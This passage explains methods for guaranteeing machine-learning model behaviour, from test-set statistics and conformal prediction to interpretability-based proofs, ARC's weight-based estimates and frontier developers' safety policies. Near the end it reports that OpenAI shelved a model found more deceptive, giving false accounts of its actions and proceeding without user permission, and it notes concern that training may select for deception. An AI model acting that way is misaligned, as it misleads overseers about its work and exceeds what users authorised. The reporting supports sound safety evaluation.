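Reusing the test set does more damage when the scores influence what the developer builds next. Suppose the labels are coin tosses. The developer creates 1,000 random functions, reverses all the answers of any function that scores below 50% on the test set, and combines the resulting functions by majority vote. The combined function gets about 60% of the 10,000 test examples right, but only 50% of new ones. The margin of 2.3 points doesn't apply to the combined function, because the developer used the test scores to construct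 it.

Detecting rare failures requires far larger tests. The database model in the earlier example fails on one request in 10,000, so a test with 10,000 random requests has a 37% chance of missing the problem. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million, a developer needs about three million tests without a failure, or 4.7 million with one failure. Someone also has to judge whether each output is a failure, and if an expert needs ten minutes per output, three million tests take 500,000 hours.

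### A range for each prediction

A held-out test gives one error rate for all inputs. *Conformal prediction* uses held-out examples to turn each prediction into a range that probably contains the right answer. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes a simple version called *split* conformal prediction. Suppose a doctor wants to predict how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, in mmHg.

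1. Train any model on one part of the data.
2. Run it on the other part, the *calibration set*, and sort the sizes of its errors. Suppose there are nine calibration patients, with errors of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 15.
3. To cover the right answer with probability 1 − α using n calibration examples, take the kth smallest error, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. For 80% coverage and nine patients, k is 8, so the error is 9.
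4. Add this error to each new prediction and subtract it. If the model predicts a drop of 12, the range is 3 to 21.

The proof uses only the ranks of the errors. If the new patient comes from the same source as the other nine, the new error is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. The range excludes the right answer only if the new error ranks ninth or tenth, which happens 20% of the time.

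This argument doesn't depend on the model's architecture, size or training. Even a terrible model gets the guaranteed coverage, but its large errors make the ranges wide. Too few calibration examples also make the ranges useless. For 95% coverage with nine patients, k would be 10, and since there is no tenth error, the range has to be infinite. A finite range at this coverage requires at least 19 patients.

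The method also works for classifiers. The error in step 2 can be one minus the model's probability for the correct label, and the result is then a set of labels, such as "dog or wolf".

The guaranteed probability is an average over calibration sets as well as patients, so an unlucky calibration set can give lower coverage. With independent examples this effect is small. For a 90% target and 1,000 calibration examples, the true coverage is usually between 88% and 92%. *Full* conformal prediction uses all the data for both training and calibration, and the effect is then not guaranteed to be small. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an artificial error measure for which about one in ten large training sets gives ranges that never contain the right answer.

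Coverage can also fall if new patients differ from the calibration patients. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds the drop in coverage by how much the distribution of the errors changes when the new example is swapped with a calibration example. Without calibration data from the new source, a user generally has to assume a limit on this change.

### Why no method can cover every individual

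Patients care more about their own predictions than about the average. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) point out in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that a method with 95% coverage could be wrong for every patient under 25. If these patients are 4% of the total and the ranges are right for 99% of everyone else, overall coverage is still 95%.

One remedy is to calibrate each group separately, which guarantees coverage within every group. But guaranteeing 95% coverage takes at least 19 calibration patients per group. If the doctor groups patients by their answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, there are 1,048,576 groups, so the doctor needs nearly 20 million calibration patients.

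Calibrating separately for each input is impossible when the inputs are continuous, such as exact weights, because no two patients are the same. Barber and colleagues credit Vovk and, separately, Lei and Wasserman with proving that no other method can solve this problem without further assumptions. A method that guarantees 95% coverage for each individual input, whatever the source of the data, must return an infinitely long range at least 95% of the time on every source with continuous inputs.

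To see why, suppose we choose any exact description of a patient and any outcome, such as a drop of 500 mmHg, and change the source so that one patient in a billion has exactly this description and always has this outcome. A training set of 1,000 patients has only about a one-in-a-million chance of including such a patient, so the method nearly always receives the same data as before. But under the changed source, practically everyone with that description has the chosen outcome, so the range for that description must include it with 95% probability. Because the data are nearly always the same, the range must do so under the original source too. The outcome was arbitrary, so the range has to extend to every outcome, however extreme.

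A method that guarantees each patient a range containing the true outcome 95% of the time, without assumptions about the data source, can do no better than one that ignores the data and returns every possible outcome 95% of the time and nothing otherwise. This is true even if the real source is simple and smooth, because the method has to allow for sources that aren't. Assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes makes useful ranges possible again, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

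Barber and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement, 95% coverage within every group that contains at least a tenth of all patients. Ordinary conformal prediction at 99.5% achieves this, because errors on 0.5% of all patients can affect at most 5% of any such group. The resulting ranges are very wide, and they prove that no method can make them substantially narrower. Narrower ranges are possible if the designer lists in advance which groups matter. Their width then depends on the VC dimension of the collection of groups, so the size of a class matters again, although this class contains groups of patients instead of hypotheses.

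### Correcting outputs that break a rule

Conformal prediction allows a fixed share of errors. An *output check* prevents one kind of error completely, by inspecting each output and replacing it if it breaks a rule. Nishino, Nakamura and Yasuda (2022), in *Generalization Analysis on Learning with a Concurrent Verifier*, analyse such checks. The rule is a function c(x, y) that equals 1 if output y is allowed for input x, and 0 otherwise. A function h from the original class becomes

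h_c(x) = h(x) if c(x, h(x)) = 1, and otherwise some allowed output.

Applying the check to every function in a class H creates a new class H_c whose members all obey the rule. The designer can therefore certify the rule in advance, even if H contains every function. For example, a lender could require that no applicant under 18 gets a loan, and the check would turn any such approval into a rejection. With K possible outputs, finding an allowed one takes at most K evaluations of the rule.

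If the right answers always obey the rule, the check never raises the error rate, because it changes only wrong answers. But a developer who adds the check only after training may end up with a function that isn't the best one to combine with it. Suppose applicants under 18 make up 12% of the total and the class contains two functions. Function A is right about all of these applicants but wrongly rejects adults who make up 10% of the total. Function B is right about every adult but approves every applicant under 18. Their error rates are 10% and 12%, so training picks A. With the check, A's error rate is still 10%, while B's would be zero.

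Nishino and colleagues prove that this can happen only if no function in the original class is perfect. If one is perfect and training returns a function with error at most ε, the corrected function's error is within ε of the lowest in H_c. If none is perfect, the developer can include the check during training. Nishino and colleagues show that standard bounds based on the Rademacher complexity of H then also hold for H_c, whatever the rule, although a rule that contradicts the data will still raise the error rate.

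The main limitation is that the rule applies to one input and its output at a time, so it can't express monotonicity even for a function of one switch. "Always off" and "always on" are both monotone, so the rule has to allow either output for either position of the switch. It then also allows "the output is the opposite of the input", which isn't monotone. The rule can't express equivariance, Lipschitz bounds or fairness between similar applicants either, because they all compare outputs on different inputs.

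Nishino and colleagues suggest a partial solution for robustness by requiring every input near a listed example to get the same label as that example. This guarantees nothing about inputs far from all the listed examples. A check that is also allowed to run the function on other inputs can enforce more, as in the earlier example of averaging a classifier's outputs over quarter turns.

The designer also needs a rule that a program can evaluate. Checking the rule "label a picture 'dog' only if it shows a dog" would require a perfect dog classifier. Rice's theorem implies that no program can correctly check the rule "output only harmless programs" in every case, because harmlessness depends on what a program does when it runs.

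### Proofs based on how a network works

A proof of how well a network performs overall can use the way the network solves the task, which researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out from the weights. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turns such explanations into proofs of average accuracy over all possible inputs.

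One study trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer and 8,320 weights, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so testing a network on all of them is feasible and gives its exact accuracy. However, each number added to the input multiplies the work by more than 64.

The networks all used roughly the same method. Attention gives each number a weight that grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by one, so the largest number usually gets the most weight. The network then copies the numbers it attends to, in proportion to their weights. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about one input in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

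Because attention computes a weighted average, a network that is right on certain simpler inputs is also right on the inputs that mix them. A shorter proof can therefore check only the simpler inputs, which contain at most three different numbers. It saves more work by computing the contribution of each part of the network once and reusing it. Even shorter proofs replace large tables of weights with simple approximations and assume the worst about what the approximations leave out.

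| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use the explanation of attention and copying | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without one technique for adding bounds | 34.9% | 2 million |

Bounding two parts of a network separately gives a loose bound when their contributions partly cancel. Interval bounds are also loose for this reason, and the technique missing from the last row reduces the looseness. If both parts depend on the same number, the technique moves everything that depends only on that number from the second part into the first before taking minimums, which preserves the cancellation.

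The explanation also affects the bound. Among proofs of similar length, the bound was tighter for networks that matched the simple approximation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess explanations, since a better explanation should give a shorter proof or a tighter bound.

The biggest obstacle to extending this method is that small unexplained errors accumulate. If a hundred independent errors are each +1 or −1, their sum is typically about 10 in size, but a proof that uses no information about their signs has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues approximated the product of several weight matrices very accurately with a single pattern. When they approximated each matrix separately, the proof had to allow for an error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the bound became vacuous. They suspect there is often no short explanation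 of why such errors cancel in practice. Their networks also lacked the ReLU-type layers found in ordinary transformers, and nobody has shown that the method works for a large language model.

### Estimating behaviour from the weights

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has since developed such estimates. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any inputs.

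If the input to a single ReLU unit is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the unit's average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average from 100 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.06.

For a whole network, Wu and colleagues track the distribution of the units' values from layer to layer. We can calculate exactly how multiplying by the weights changes the means and variances. A ReLU distorts a bell curve, but each unit in the next layer adds up hundreds of these values, which makes its sum close to a bell curve again. To correct for the remaining difference, the method tracks *cumulants*. The first cumulants are the means, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution is from a bell curve.

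The experiments used ReLU networks with random weights and up to 256 units per layer. With two hidden layers, the squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers (327,680 weights), it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed number of layers and certain activation functions, their method reduces computation relative to sampling by a factor proportional to the width when the required error is small enough.

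The method is especially useful for rare events. Estimating an event's probability p from N random inputs gives an average squared error of about p/N, while always guessing zero gives p². Sampling is therefore worse than guessing zero when p is below 1/N. Wu and colleagues compared their method with sampling 5,695 inputs, which took similar computation. For events with a probability of about one in 570,000, their method's typical error was less than 30% of the true probability.

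These estimates aren't certificates, because the theorem bounds only the average error over random weights, and the estimate for a particular network could be far off. Training also gives weights a structure that random weights lack, and the method has good guarantees only for random ones. Wu and colleagues trained a network eight units wide to imitate a random one by minimising their estimate of the error. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

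*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an essay by a researcher at ARC, explains the larger plan, in which developers would estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, even if it has never done so in a test, and then train the model to lower this estimate. The essay warns against assuming that a model will behave on untested inputs as it does in tests, because training has selected the weights to look good to people and perhaps to deceive them.

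Even full access to the finished weights may not be enough to certify a network. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that nobody can feasibly learn more from its text than from running it. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing them would be no more informative than running the network. ARC therefore wants to watch training and record each structure as it forms, so a guarantee for the finished model would require preparation before training starts.

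Much of ARC's plan is still missing. ARC has no general way to describe the structure that training creates, and according to the essay, its researchers don't fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this kind. Realistic inputs, such as questions to a chatbot, don't follow a simple distribution like a bell curve. The plan also needs a mathematical definition of a good outcome, which ARC has spent little time on recently.

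### What developers do now

The companies that build the most capable models rely mainly on tests. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that developers' policies typically call for evaluations during training and before and after deployment. The policies also set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards are inadequate.

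In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because of such tests. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave false accounts of what it had or hadn't done, and continued with tasks without asking the user's permission. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and avoiding "laziness". GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness but wasn't reliable enough to release.

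These tests showed that the model had a problem without any theory of its hypothesis class. Passing such tests is much weaker evidence that a model is safe. The margin of 1.4 percentage points applies only if the test tasks are a random sample of the tasks that users will set, but developers design many of their tests to provoke bad behaviour. Developers also repeat tests on successive versions of a model and use the results to improve it, so the model is no longer independent of the tests.

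Tests before release also come too late to prevent harm during training and internal use. Many of the publicly known security incidents with OpenAI's agents involved internal models that the company never planned to release. OpenAI has since added a monitoring system to catch misbehaviour by its agents more quickly. Unlike the output checks above, such a system isn't guaranteed to recognise every harmful action.

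Another approach is the *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, which can combine proofs, test results and expert judgement. A safety case is therefore broader than a certificate but usually less conclusive.

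OpenAI proposed safety cases for training in the same month that it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counted training as part of development. A developer has to write at least the first version of a safety case for training before the trained model exists. That version has to rely on what is known about the training procedure, earlier models and the safeguards around the training run, rather than on tests of the finished model.
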